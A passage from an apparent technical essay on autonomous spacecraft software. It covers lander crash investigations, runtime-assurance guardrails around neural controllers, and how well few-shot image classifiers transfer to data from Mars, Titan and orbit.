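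In March 2024 the rover entered more complex terrain, and several drives ended because AutoNav could find no route. For the next two months, people planned each drive themselves, sending the rover only as far as they could see was safe. Those 35 drives averaged 43 metres, compared with 130 metres for AutoNav's. Meanwhile, engineers reviewed the software's limits. They raised the permitted tilt from 16 to 20 degrees and cut the required clearance under the body from 25 to 20 centimetres after confirming that 20 was enough. They ran thousands of simulated drives before raising the tilt limit again, to 24 degrees. After that, drives no longer ended because AutoNav could find no route, although slippery slopes still ended some early.

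By October 2026 Perseverance had driven more than 45 kilometres, farther than any other vehicle on another world. It had used AutoNav to evaluate the terrain for over 90% of that distance, including drives in which AutoNav mapped the ground but did not choose the path. According to Verma and colleagues' figures up to September 2024, the rover chose its own path around hazards for about 75% of the distance driven by then.

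The episode in 2024 shows the traditional approach working well. The rover stopped on ground that its settings couldn't handle, people took over, and engineers found a few numbers to change and could explain what each change risked. This worked because a parked rover is fairly safe and Mars is close enough for people to send new commands almost every day. But AutoNav judges ground mainly by its shape, and soft sand can have the same shape as firm sand, so the rover may not detect the difference until its wheels slip. A learned vision network might recognise soft sand by its appearance, which is a fair argument for using one.

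### When written assumptions fail

A lander can't stop halfway down and wait for instructions. Schiaparelli, an ESA test lander, crashed on Mars on 19 October 2016 after its hand-written software calculated that it was below the ground. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), a shortened version of the official inquiry report, traces the crash to a sensor that measured how fast the lander was turning. The sensor raised a warning flag when the rate was too high to measure. Engineers believed the flag would last 15 milliseconds, but nobody had tested this after the sensor was delivered.

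When the parachute inflated, the lander swung faster than the simulations had predicted, and the sensor reached its limit. The saturation flag stayed on for much longer than 15 milliseconds. While it was on, the software assumed that the lander was turning steadily at the highest measurable rate, when it was swinging back and forth. Over 15 milliseconds, even a rate of 200 degrees a second would have added only 3 degrees of error. Instead, the error grew to about 165 degrees, so the software calculated that the lander was almost upside down when it was hanging normally under its parachute.

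The radar then began to supply good measurements of the distance to the ground. The software converted each distance *r* into an altitude *h* using the lander's estimated angle from the vertical, *θ*:

$$h = r\cos\theta$$

With a distance of 3.7 kilometres and an angle of 165 degrees, the calculated altitude is about −3.6 kilometres. No check ruled out a negative altitude. The software did compare the radar with its other measurements, and they disagreed for more than five seconds. But engineers had assumed that any disagreement would be due to a radar error. Because the lander couldn't land without the radar, they had also programmed the software to use it anyway after a set time. The design had no check on the estimated angle.

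The software released the parachute because the calculated altitude was below the limit for the final descent. It then fired the thrusters for 3 seconds instead of the planned 30, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*. The software was designed to switch the thrusters off when the sum of the lander's kinetic and potential energy fell below a threshold. The calculated altitude was large and negative, which made the sum far too low, so the thrusters stopped as soon as the software allowed. Schiaparelli fell from about 3.7 kilometres and hit the ground at roughly 150 metres per second.

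The Japanese company ispace lost its Hakuto-R Mission 1 lander in April 2023 because the software discarded a correct measurement. The lander kept a running estimate of its altitude, and engineers had added a filter to reject altimeter readings that were too far from the estimate, in case the altimeter broke. ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023) explains that the measured altitude rose sharply when the lander passed over a cliff about 3 kilometres high at the rim of a crater. The filter classified the change as a fault, and the software ignored the altimeter from then on.

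The estimate reached zero while the lander was still about 5 kilometres up and descending at less than 1 metre per second. At that speed, the rest of the descent would have taken nearly an hour and a half. The lander kept descending until its fuel ran out, then fell. ispace had changed the landing site after a major design review in February 2021, and its simulations did not adequately cover the terrain along the new route. According to Deccan Herald's *Software glitch led to Japanese moon lander crash, finds investigation*, the company thought Atlas, a crater more than 80 kilometres wide, would be a more interesting place to land.

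NASA's engineers designed the Ingenuity helicopter for up to five test flights on Mars over flat, pebbly ground, but it made 72 flights in almost three years. Its navigation software estimated its speed by tracking visible features on the ground with a downward-facing camera. On its last flight, on 18 January 2024, Ingenuity was among steep sand ripples with few features. JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) describes what probably happened. The helicopter climbed to 12 metres and hovered, but about 20 seconds after take-off the software could no longer find enough features to track. Because its speed estimates were poor, the helicopter touched down with too much sideways motion. It hit a slope and tilted quickly, which overloaded the spinning blades and broke all four.

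Investigators were less certain about this crash. Håvard Grip of JPL, Ingenuity's first pilot, said the available data fit several scenarios, and that missing surface texture was the most likely. SpaceNews reported that Grip also told a meeting of the American Geophysical Union in December 2024 that steep local slopes might have contributed.

### The defenders' reply

These programs failed much as a neural network does on unfamiliar input. They kept calculating altitudes and speeds after an assumption behind the calculations stopped being true. Hand-written rules alone therefore don't protect a mission from surprises. At Bennu, people avoided trouble because they saw the rocks before the touchdown and had time to choose another method.

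Defenders can reply that investigators could explain what went wrong and say what to change. The Schiaparelli inquiry recommended checking that the altitude is never negative and that it doesn't fall from 3.7 kilometres to below zero in one second. It is easy to see that either check would have caught the error. Tolker-Nielsen also reports a second mistake, a wrong sign in the handling of the overloaded sensor, but tests after the flight showed that it hadn't affected the outcome. If a neural network had caused the crash, investigators might have found that the parachute's motion was outside its training data, and engineers could have retrained it with more violent swings. But retraining can change how a network behaves in other situations, so they would have had to test all of it again.

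This advantage depends on records as well as readable code. Schiaparelli transmitted data throughout its descent, while Ingenuity's investigators had less data and could identify only a most likely cause. An explanation also comes too late to save the vehicle that crashed, so it is most useful to a programme that sends a series of landers, as at Mars or the Moon, and much less useful to a mission that may be the only one of its kind for decades.

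A second reply is that the engineers did not apply their own methods fully. Schiaparelli's simulations had already produced turning rates above 150 degrees per second, and NASA's experience with supersonic parachutes suggested that violent motion was likely. ispace knew that Atlas had a rim. In both cases, people had the relevant information but did not use it in the software or its tests. Better reviews might have saved both landers, so the crashes are poor evidence that rules can't cope with new places. For the same reason, they are poor evidence of how well rules would cope with a place like Europa, where nobody may have the relevant information. People can also claim after almost any crash that a better review would have caught the problem.

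The most persuasive reply is that a learned system would probably have had the same trouble. Engineers would have trained a network for Schiaparelli in simulation, and the project's simulator understated the parachute's motion. They could have varied that motion at random, but a team that underestimated it might well have chosen too narrow a range. A more detailed NASA model produced many swings beyond the sensor's limit, and knowing this would have helped with either kind of software. A network for Hakuto-R would have been equally unprepared if its training runs had left out the crater rim. Ingenuity's camera provided little information over smooth sand, whatever program was using it. A network might have learned to recognise the danger, but a hand-written rule that counted the features being tracked could have done so too.

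The traditional position is therefore strongest when a vehicle can stop safely and people have time to study the problem. How much the delay harms a mission depends on how long the mission can wait. Perseverance made short, human-planned drives for two months while engineers worked out how to handle new terrain, and it still went on to set a distance record. A lander with 20 days on Europa would end its mission long before engineers had finished similar work.

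## The case for learned systems inside enforced limits

Some engineers want to fly neural networks without having to trust them fully. They propose letting the network choose what to do and putting a much simpler program, the guardrail, between it and the thrusters or motors. Engineers must then prove that the guardrail works, which is easier than proving that the network does, because the guardrail doesn't have to perform the mission well.

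Military aircraft already use the idea to protect pilots. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A collision-avoidance program calculated that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled its wings level and pulled it up. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the episode to introduce guardrails because the program needed only the aircraft's motion and a map of the ground, not a model of the pilot. A guardrail can likewise check a neural network's commands without modelling how the network produces them.

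Engineers can therefore change the network without proving the guardrail again. This partly answers the objection that nobody has tested a system that adapts in flight, since the same limits apply before and after an update. In their 2026 framework, Hobbs and colleagues expect that if spacecraft start training networks on board, safety will depend heavily on guardrails and watchdogs, because there will be little chance to test each new version. They add that a network that learns continuously will need further verification methods.

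### Switching, predicting and filtering

A guardrail has to account for both where the vehicle is and what it can still do. A car two feet from a wall and heading straight for it at 100 miles an hour hasn't hit anything, but no driver could stop it in time. Engineers therefore call a state safe only if the vehicle can stay within its limits from then on.

Take a small spacecraft that approaches a larger one in a straight line and must not touch it. Let *d* be the distance between them in metres and *v* the closing speed. The thrusters can slow the craft by at most *a* = 0.02 metres per second, each second. Ignoring the effects of the orbit, it needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop, so its safety margin is

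$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 1 metre per second the stopping distance is 25 metres. From 100 metres away, the craft has a margin of 75 metres.

The simplest guardrail is a switch. It passes every command from the network until the margin is almost zero, then cuts the network off and fires the braking thrusters at full power. Engineers can check such a rule thoroughly, but the intervention is abrupt. If the switch returns control to the network as soon as the margin is positive again, it may alternate rapidly between the two and wear out the hardware. Many designs therefore keep the backup in charge for longer. The F-16's program continues its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the ground. Some backups only rescue the vehicle, for example by turning a satellite's solar panels to the Sun and contacting Earth. Others are simpler controllers that can complete the task.

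A simple formula describes braking in a straight line, but there may be none for a rover moving over rubble. In that case, a guardrail can simulate the network's command followed by the backup manoeuvre. It checks that the vehicle would break no limit on the way and would end in a state where it could remain, such as parked on level ground or in a clear orbit. If the simulation passes, the vehicle carries out the command. If it fails, the vehicle carries out the backup manoeuvre that passed one step earlier, so it always has a manoeuvre that the guardrail has already checked. The weakness of this method is that a long prediction magnifies any error in the model or the sensors.

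A filter tries to change each command as little as possible. It relies on a control barrier function, a formula like *h* that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), an overview of the method, links the interest in it partly to machines that must work in unknown and unstructured places. The filter limits how quickly the margin may shrink:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

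Engineers choose the number *α*. If it is 0.02 per second, the margin may fall by at most 2% of its current value each second. The permitted rate shrinks along with the margin, so the margin can approach zero but never pass it. For the approaching spacecraft, a little algebra turns the inequality into a cap on *u*, its acceleration towards the target:

$$u \le a\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right)$$

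At 100 metres and 1 metre per second, the cap is 0.01. If the network commands an acceleration of 0.02, the filter cuts it to 0.01. It leaves any command below the cap unchanged. At 50 metres and the same speed, the cap is −0.01, so the craft has to brake with at least half its power. At 25 metres it has to brake fully, as it would with the switch.

With several thrusters and several limits, the filter looks for the permitted command nearest to the one that the network chose:

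$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{u} \; \lVert u - u_{\text{network}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{such that every limit's inequality holds}$$

*The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes a US Air Force Research Laboratory project that designed a guardrail to enforce 14 limits at once, including those on motion, power, temperature and distance from other objects. A single filter enforced most of them, and a switch handled those that didn't fit the filter's mathematics, such as a limit on fuel use. A human supervisor could set the limits and override the network with scripted commands. The project evaluated its mission in simulation. In related work, *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of networks and guardrails on drones that imitated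 spacecraft motion.

### A network that only ranks routes

On a rover, existing hand-written software can enforce the limits on a learned system. Perseverance's AutoNav ranks possible routes, then checks them for safety, starting with the best. *Machine Learning for Mars Exploration* (2021) notes that if none of the top routes passes, the software works through the rest of the list, which takes a lot of computing. *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (2020) adds a neural network that estimates which routes are likely to pass and moves them up the list. The network can't approve a route, so if it ranks them badly, the rover loses time or takes a detour but still drives only where the hand-written checks allow.

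The network made routes in complex terrain more efficient and could greatly reduce the time spent on checks with only a small drop in the share of successful drives. A hand-designed ranking rule also improved on the standard software, though the network did better on most measures.

*MLNav* (2022) then tested the approach on terrain data from two days of Perseverance's mission. The network had trained only on artificial terrain produced before landing, so this was a zero-shot test on real Martian ground. In most planning cycles, the first route on its list passed the check. The routes were hardly any shorter, because the ground was easy and the standard software already found good ones. Two days of easy terrain is weak evidence, but a bad result would have done little harm, which is the design's main advantage.

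### A neural network steering a satellite

The most detailed flight test of this position comes from the Aerospace Corporation, a US non-profit research organisation. In October 2026 Hobbs and colleagues reported that a neural network had steered a small satellite in low Earth orbit. The network had to keep a fixed sensor within 30 degrees of a chosen direction and at least 45 degrees from the Sun. It chose a series of orientations, and conventional software controlled the wheels that turned the satellite to each one.

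The team trained the network in a simulation based on textbook equations, then searched the same simulation for situations that made it fail. Next they used a more detailed model of the satellite. In ten further tests, the network ran on the type of processor that would fly, connected to a simulated spacecraft. Eight more tests added a twin of the satellite's attitude control board. The processor tests exposed an error in how the commanded orientations were calculated and showed that new commands were arriving before the spacecraft had settled from the last one. Neither fault came from what the network had learned, and a guardrail might have hidden both by correcting their effects.

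In orbit, the network held the sensor near its target until the Sun approached that part of the sky, then turned it away. The satellite stayed outside the 45-degree Sun limit throughout. At about 1,250 seconds, it was no longer within 30 degrees of the target. When the team later ran the simulations from the satellite's actual starting conditions, the simulated orientations mostly matched those in flight to within 5 degrees, with larger differences just after big turns.

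The watchdog was BetterNet, a statistical model that the team had fitted to simulated runs. It used the activity inside the network to estimate the probability that the satellite would meet both requirements. On the flight data, its estimate began to fall clearly at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes before the pointing failed. That is long enough to switch to another controller or postpone an observation.

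However, BetterNet also calculates how unusual a situation is compared with the simulated runs, and that score stayed low. The scenario was in-distribution, so the flight did not test whether the watchdog could recognise an unfamiliar kind of trouble. The trouble it predicted was also fairly easy to foresee. If the Sun comes within 15 degrees of the target direction, no controller can keep the sensor both within 30 degrees of the target and at least 45 degrees from the Sun. The Sun's path is predictable, so a hand-written calculation could warn of that conflict hours ahead.

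Hobbs and colleagues left the guardrail's performance to later work. The published results therefore support the network and, more cautiously, the watchdog, but reveal little about the guardrail, which enforces the limits. Other flights add only a little evidence. InnoCube's monitor never had to switch off its network. Lu and colleagues describe a test with Astrobee, a free-flying robot on the International Space Station, in which the first attempt to return to the dock under a learned controller triggered a safe recovery, as a guardrail should. The second attempt succeeded, but it needed an operator on hand to start it.

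### Steering a navigation model away from risk

JPL's study of the navigation model NoMaD also shows how a guardrail can help on unfamiliar ground. Thakker and colleagues combined the version they had tuned on local driving with a hand-written risk estimate, based on physics and on a terrain map the robot built as it moved.

The map is uncertain, so each possible route has a range of possible costs. The team scored routes by conditional value-at-risk, which is the average over the worst cases. For a cost *R* and a level *β*, the formula is

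$$\text{CVaR}_\beta(R) = \min_z \left( z + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(R - z,\, 0)]}{1-\beta} \right)$$

With *β* at 0.8, this gives the average of the worst 20% of outcomes. For example, a route over loose rubble might have ten equally likely outcomes, with a penalty of 1 in eight of them, 6 in one and 10 in another. The ordinary average is 2.4, but the worst two outcomes average 8. A longer route on firm ground might have a penalty of 3 in every case, so both averages would be 3. If the limit on the worst-20% average is 5, the robot may take the firm route but not the rubble, even though the rubble has the lower ordinary average.

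NoMaD produces a route by diffusion, starting with random waypoints and refining them over many steps. Adding a risk penalty at each step makes the model trade risk against progress. A weak penalty lets unsafe routes through, and a strong one removes good routes as well. Thakker and colleagues used a projection step instead. Before each refinement, the software checks whether the new route would exceed the risk limit, and if so moves it back into the safe region. Early in the process, it draws new random numbers until the route is acceptable. Later, it blends the route with the previous version, which had already passed. In the final steps, it shrinks the route towards standing still, on the assumption that a robot in a safe place remains safe if it doesn't move.

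The team compared the versions on a wheeled robot in simulation and on the four-legged robot in the Mars Yard, again counting falls and steps onto high-risk hazards as safety failures.

| Test | Version of NoMaD | Safety failures | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Untuned | 100% | 0% |
| Simulation | Tuned | 50% | 46.67% |
| Simulation | Tuned, with a plain filter | 0% | 46.67% |
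| Simulation | Tuned, with risk guidance | 0% | 50% |
| Mars Yard, easy | Untuned | 100% | 0% |
| Mars Yard, easy | Tuned | 30% | 70% |
| Mars Yard, easy | Tuned, with risk guidance | 6.67% | 66.67% |
| Mars Yard, hard | Untuned | 100% | 0% |
| Mars Yard, hard | Tuned | 48.57% | 25.92% |
| Mars Yard, hard | Tuned, with risk guidance | 14.28% | 23.07% |

Guidance cut safety failures by a factor of about four and a half on the easy course and nearly three and a half on the hard one, without further training. That is a large gain, but a rover that fell or hit a serious hazard on one drive in seven would not last long on Europa. In theory, the projection step guarantees that every route satisfies the risk limit, but the guarantee applies only to the risk the software estimates, and the real risk can be higher.

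Guidance also did not help the robot reach its goal, and on the hard course the robot got there slightly less often than before. The two rates together suggest that well over half of the guided runs ended safely but without reaching the goal. Thakker and colleagues explain that in cluttered places the robot dodged an obstacle, lost sight of its goal and had too little memory to find it again.

The plain filter cut each route off at the last waypoint before a predicted collision. To the team's surprise, it did almost as well in simulation as the more elaborate guidance method. They attribute this to NoMaD, which was biased towards obstacles unlike those in its training data and hadn't learned to offer several different ways around them, so guidance had few good alternatives to work with. They expect guidance to help better models more. With NoMaD, the result suggests that most of the protection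 came from simply having a hand-written check.

In the study, the untuned model ran without a guardrail and never reached a goal. A perfect guardrail might have kept that robot from falling, but it could not have enabled the robot to find its way to a goal.

### Where guardrails fall short

A guardrail enforces only the limits that someone wrote down. A rover with a limit on tilt can drive onto level ground that is too soft to hold it, as Spirit did. It can also turn away from a scientifically valuable rock without breaking any limit. Guardrails handle scientific mistakes worst, because nobody can state in advance what an unexpected discovery would look like. In their tutorial, Hobbs and colleagues quote a view that writing specifications is "arguably the biggest bottleneck" in checking autonomous systems.

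Supporters of guardrails point out that stating a limit takes much less knowledge than describing good behaviour. An engineer who knows nothing about Europa's ice can still require the rover to keep its battery above a certain charge and its tilt below a certain angle. These limits come from the vehicle, which engineers can measure on Earth. The argument works well for power, temperature and pointing, but less well for driving, because how steep a slope the rover can manage depends on the ground as well as the wheels.

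A guardrail also depends on sensors and models that may be wrong. Suppose Schiaparelli had carried a rule against releasing its parachute more than two kilometres above the ground. The rule would have allowed the release at 3.7 kilometres, because the software had calculated an altitude below zero. An error in the model can also make a guardrail fail. If the thrusters in the earlier example could slow the craft at only 0.015 metres per second squared instead of 0.02, switching 25 metres from the target would be too late, and the craft would hit the target at half a metre per second.

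Engineers have partial remedies for both problems. They can check whether readings are plausible, as the Schiaparelli inquiry recommended. The F-16's program monitors the systems that support it and doesn't intervene if one has failed, since a faulty navigation unit might otherwise make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. But an F-16 has a pilot to take over when the program doesn't intervene, while a spacecraft would be left under the control of the unverified network. For errors in the model, engineers can require the inequality to hold for every value in a stated range. Planning for the weaker thrusters raises the stopping distance only to 33 metres. For a wheel on unknown ice, a range that covered the real uncertainty might be so wide that the rover could hardly move.

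Too much caution is also a problem. In *DiffCVaR*, a study of robots in crowds, Wang, Kim and colleagues (2026) warn that a fixed, cautious risk setting can make a robot timid or leave it with no command that satisfies every limit. They also note that a guardrail added after training can lead to poor behaviour because the network never learned to work with it. Training the two together can help, but in the Air Force project, Hobbs and colleagues found that networks trained behind a guardrail came to depend on it to get them out of risky situations, unless the training also rewarded them for staying safe themselves, for instance by penalising each intervention. Such a dependent network is a poor choice where the guardrail's assumptions might fail.

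The hardest requirement is a safe fallback. A rover can park, and a satellite can turn its panels to the Sun. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) extends the idea to vehicles whose perception has failed. Its method plans every move so that the vehicle can still reach a region where it can stay safe without knowing its full state. In simulation, the method sometimes triggered the fallback when there was no danger, and it could not return to normal operation afterwards. On Europa, a rover that stopped for a false alarm just after losing contact might wait about 45 hours for someone to restart it.

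During a critical event such as Dragonfly's descent, when even safe mode will be off, the spacecraft may have no safe state in which to wait, so its only fallback is another way of landing. Supporters accept this and suggest a simpler, hand-written landing program. If a network picked the landing site, for example, the guardrail could reject a site that looked too steep in the laser scan, and the hand-written program would choose another while the lander still had enough power to reach it.

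Such a mission may not need the network if the hand-written program can land by itself. The tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues similarly advises that if a simple controller meets the requirements, engineers should use it and leave out the guardrail, which adds cost, testing and more parts that can fail. The network is worth having only if it does noticeably better than the backup most of the time and the backup is good enough for the rest. Both conditions are easy to meet when the task is choosing which rock to photograph. For a first landing on an unknown surface, engineers may not be able to show that the backup is good enough, and then the guardrail would have no backup that is known to be safe.

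## How well few-shot learners generalise to mission data

Supporters of all three positions need to know how often a learned system will be right in a place unlike its training data. If a few local examples were enough to make it reliable, guardrails and backup programs would rarely have to act, and much of the case against learned systems would disappear. A system that was still wrong half the time after seeing those examples would leave most decisions to the backup.

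### What theory promises

Mathematical guarantees for few-shot learning usually assume that new tasks resemble the training tasks. In a typical result, a system trains on many small tasks, each with a few labelled examples. If a new task is drawn at random from the same pool, the system's average error on it will be close to its average error on the training tasks, and the difference shrinks as the number of training tasks grows. Researchers who train on satellite images of some parts of Earth and test on others roughly meet this condition, but a Europa lander does not, because its tasks are not drawn at random from the pool used for training.

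A standard bound, which the computer scientist Shai Ben-David and colleagues published in 2010, covers the case where the new place differs from the old one. Take a classifier *h* that answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the ground is firm. Let *S* be the domain it was trained in and *T* the new one, and let *ε* be the share of pictures it gets wrong in each. Then

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + D(S,T) + \lambda$$

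The error in the new domain is at most the error in the old one, plus a distance between the two domains, plus a term for labels that conflict.

The distance *D* depends only on the pictures. Two classifiers that the training method could produce may disagree more often in one domain than in the other, and *D* is the largest such difference in disagreement rate for any pair. If two networks disagree on 2% of pictures of ice on Earth and would disagree on 40% of pictures from Europa, *D* is at least 0.38. Tests on Earth could hardly distinguish these two networks, even though they would behave very differently on Europa.

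The last term is the smallest combined error that any single classifier could achieve in the two domains:

$$\lambda = \min_{h'} \big( \varepsilon_S(h') + \varepsilon_T(h') \big)$$

*λ* is large when things that look the same have different labels. Suppose smooth, bright ice is always firm on Earth and always loose on Europa, and makes up 30% of the pictures in both places. Whichever label a classifier gives this ice, it will be wrong in one of the two places, so *λ* is at least 0.3. If the classifier's error on Earth is 5%, the bound allows an error of 73% or more on Europa, which is worse than random guessing.

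Before arrival, a team can measure only the first term. To estimate *D*, it needs pictures of the new place like those the vehicle will take, and no existing picture of Europa is sharp enough to show what a rover would see. To estimate *λ*, it also needs correct labels for those pictures, which means finding out which ice is firm. A rover could begin to estimate *D* from its own pictures soon after landing, but to estimate *λ* it would have to test the ground, and a few tests would give only a rough estimate.

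The bound is an upper limit on error, and a classifier may do much better. However, the theory gives no reason to expect this on a particular world, so the evidence for few-shot learning has to come from experiments.

### Ten examples per class

ESA's OPS-SAT competition tested few-shot learning on pictures from a working satellite. Meoni and colleagues cut some of the pictures into 1,941 200-by-200-pixel tiles and asked experts to label them by type of land cover. They kept a tile only if at least six of eight votes agreed. They dropped desert because it was very rare and hard to recognise, which left eight types: farmland, cloud, mountain, natural land, river, sea ice, snow and water.

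ESA's *The OPS-SAT case dataset* (2022) contains the ten labelled tiles of each type and 26 unlabelled pictures given to competition entrants. They could change only the parameters of the assigned network, EfficientNet-lite0. The organisers kept back 588 labelled tiles for the test, all from different pictures than the training tiles. Between July and October 2022, 41 teams made 891 valid submissions.

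The test set had 114 cloud tiles but only 31 river tiles, so ranking by accuracy would have favoured teams that neglected the rarer types. The organisers ranked the entries by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the network's accuracy, and *p*ₑ is the accuracy its answers would have on average if they were shuffled randomly among the tiles. The winning network was right on 67.9% of the tiles, and its shuffled answers would have been right on about 15.7%, so its kappa was (0.679 − 0.157) / (1 − 0.157), or 0.62. A network that labelled every tile "cloud" would have an accuracy of 19% and a kappa of zero.

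| Entry | Kappa | Accuracy | Labelled tiles used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline | 0.46 | 46.2% | 80, plus unlabelled tiles |
| Ubotica (third) | 0.53 | 59.7% | About 3,000 to 7,000 |
| Capgemini (second) | 0.59 | 65.6% | 12,583 |
| Inovor Technologies (first) | 0.62 | 67.9% | Not disclosed |

The baseline's reported accuracy and kappa can't both be right for these test tiles. Chance agreement is at least 5%, the share of the rarest type, so a kappa of 0.46 requires an accuracy of at least 49%. The other teams' results suggest the baseline's accuracy was about 54%. If so, the winner beat the baseline by roughly 14 percentage points instead of 22.

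The baseline is the closest of these entries to what a spacecraft could do without help. It learned from the 80 labelled tiles and from its own labels for other tiles. When it was more than 95% confident in its label for a slightly altered version of a tile, the training program taught it to give the same label to a heavily altered version.

All three top teams addressed the shortage of labels by making more by hand. Capgemini labelled 3,679 tiles, added pictures from a public collection after adjusting their colours to match the satellite's, and had people review 2,808 of its network's labels. Ubotica labelled the 26 raw pictures pixel by pixel and cut them into about 5,000 tiles. Inovor found more of the satellite's pictures in ESA's public photo album, which supplied about three-quarters of its final training set. It also used its leaderboard scores to judge whether its less certain labels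 were helping.

The winning score therefore overstates how well few-shot learning works on its own. A team of people achieved it in four months with ten official examples per class, extra pictures and regular feedback from half of the hidden test. Meoni and colleagues suspect that methods with no human labelling were not competitive, and they call for better automatic labelling because hand labelling is too expensive to keep up with the data.

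### The missing snowy mountains

The organisers took the ten training tiles for each type from those on which all the labellers agreed. Labellers tended to disagree about mountains with snow or marble, so the mountain examples had neither. The test tiles needed less agreement and included such mountains. Among the top three teams' networks, the best at identifying mountains found only 52 of the 99 mountain tiles, and Meoni and colleagues conclude that none of the three teams' methods made up for the bias in the training tiles.

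Mission scientists could easily make the same mistake. Someone labelling ten pictures of an unfamiliar surface will probably start with the ones they are sure about, so a network trained on them will have no difficult examples. The bound's distance term is relevant even here, because the way people chose the examples made the training tiles differ from the test tiles, although both came from the same camera over the same planet.

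Extra labels did not make the networks accurate on every class either. Capgemini's network, trained on 12,583 tiles, recognised none of the 36 farmland tiles, although its overall accuracy was nearly two-thirds. All three networks often mistook farmland for natural land. Only Inovor's network found more than 45% of the river tiles, and most of the rivers that the networks missed were narrow compared with the tile.

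After the competition, the organisers uploaded Inovor's network to the satellite. Its outputs in orbit always matched those of the same network on the ground, which confirmed that the software worked. But the new pictures had no labels, so nobody could calculate the network's accuracy. The organisers discarded pictures that were too distorted for people to classify and judged the network's outputs on the rest by eye. The network was mostly right about tiles full of cloud but less reliable with mountains and snow. It traced one broad river well but only part of another.

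Meoni and colleagues write that the best models were "equally effective in space", but a few pictures without agreed labels are not enough to establish that. A few-shot learner on a new world would also be hard to assess, because there would be no agreed labels to check it against.

### From Earth to Titan

Researchers have since tested whether better preparation helps a system learn more from a few examples. *Analysis of Few-Shot Transfer Learning for Image Classification on Spacecraft* (2025) compares two few-shot methods with conventional training on satellite pictures of a different resolution from the existing labelled ones. In the hardest test, the system had to choose among five classes after seeing one example of each. Further training on related satellite pictures improved accuracy by up to 18%, compared with an encoder trained only on unrelated ones. Without any related pictures,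 the better few-shot method, LaplacianShot, beat conventional training by 4%, which suggests that relevant data could matter considerably more than the choice of method.

*Few shot Classification for Meso-cloud formations* (Vos, 2026) tested transfer between cloud patterns over the North Atlantic and the south-eastern Pacific. On tasks with four or six classes, networks that started from random parameters averaged a little under 40% accuracy with one example per class and about 54% with 25. With one example per class, a network quickly learned to label all its training pictures correctly but often failed on new ones.

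Pretraining on ordinary photographs and on clouds from the other region raised accuracy to about the level of conventional training on a large labelled set. This is encouraging for few-shot learning, but both sets of images showed clouds over Earth's oceans and came from the same type of satellite instrument.

The move from Earth to Titan is much larger. The Cassini spacecraft imaged much of Titan with radar, and geologists used these and other observations to map its plains, dunes, lakes, craters and labyrinths (mazes of ridges and valleys). *CETUS* (Lee, 2026) uses three encoders that other researchers had trained on pictures from Earth. DINOv2 had learned from ordinary photographs, and DOFA and CROMA from satellite data.

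For each encoder, Lee trained one simple classifier on 334 radar images of Earth and another on 334 of Titan, with each class the same size in both sets. Lee then tested both classifiers on 10,292 images of Titan and scored them by F1, averaged over the five classes. F1 is high only if a classifier finds most examples of a class and its predictions of that class are usually correct.

| Encoder | F1 after training on Earth labels | F1 after training on Titan labels |
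|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 18.3% | 43.3% |
| DOFA | 9.3% | 25.8% |
| CROMA | 11.5% | 36.0% |

Labels from Titan more than doubled every encoder's score. In a related test with all the available Earth images, a classifier that used only simple brightness statistics scored 23.8% on Titan, beating the best of the three encoders, which scored 18.8%.

Terrain may explain only part of the gap. The radars also worked at different frequencies, the images were processed differently, and some of the Earth labels were faulty, with 42 of the images covering Arctic areas with no mapped land. A real mission can have some of these problems too, as WorldFloods did when its camera changed.

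Lee also measured how far apart the three encoders placed images of Earth, Venus and Titan, using a statistic loosely related to *D* but easier to calculate. Earth and Titan were the closest pair with every encoder. Classifiers trained on Earth images still did badly on Titan, even though Earth was the closer of the two available training sources, so a short distance between image sets does not guarantee that the labels will transfer.

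Rare terrain was hard to classify even with plenty of local data. In a larger experiment, Lee trained classifiers on more than 12,000 images of Titan at a time, and the average F1 for craters stayed below 4%. The CROMA classifier found 7 of the 132 crater images and wrongly labelled 477 others as craters. Two features on the geologists' map accounted for 82 of the 132 images, so the classifiers had far fewer distinct craters than crater images to learn from.

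When Lee fine-tuned the last two layers of each encoder on the Titan labels, the average F1 over six classes rose from 36.8% to 41.2% for DINOv2 but fell from 35.9% to 15.7% for DOFA.

### Pretraining on the right world

In *Mars-Bench*, Purohit, Gajera and colleagues (2025) collected 20 sets of labelled Mars images, with tasks such as finding craters, frost and landslides. They compared an encoder trained on ordinary photographs with three trained on satellite pictures of Earth. The photographic encoder did better, even though satellite pictures might seem the better preparation for viewing Mars from orbit. It had learned from 14 million pictures, while each of the others had learned from a million or fewer, and Purohit and colleagues suggest that the number and variety of pictures may explain the result. This supports the optimists, because engineers can add variety before launch.

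Features learned from photographs can also work very well on Mars when there are enough labels. In *MANTLE*, Durai and Doran (2026) propose that a rover carry one frozen encoder and that people on Earth train small extra layers for each new task and send them up. They used DINOv2 as the encoder, without further training on Mars images. The added layers learned to recognise seven kinds of landform with 92.6% accuracy from 350 images of each.

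Other layers learned to outline boulders in the Curiosity rover's pictures. Their outlines overlapped the correct ones by 73.5% in pictures from later parts of the drive, compared with 75.3% in the validation pictures. This is strong evidence that features learned on Earth can be useful on Mars. But 350 examples per class is far more than a handful, and the boulder layers were trained on 4,892 pictures with human-checked outlines.

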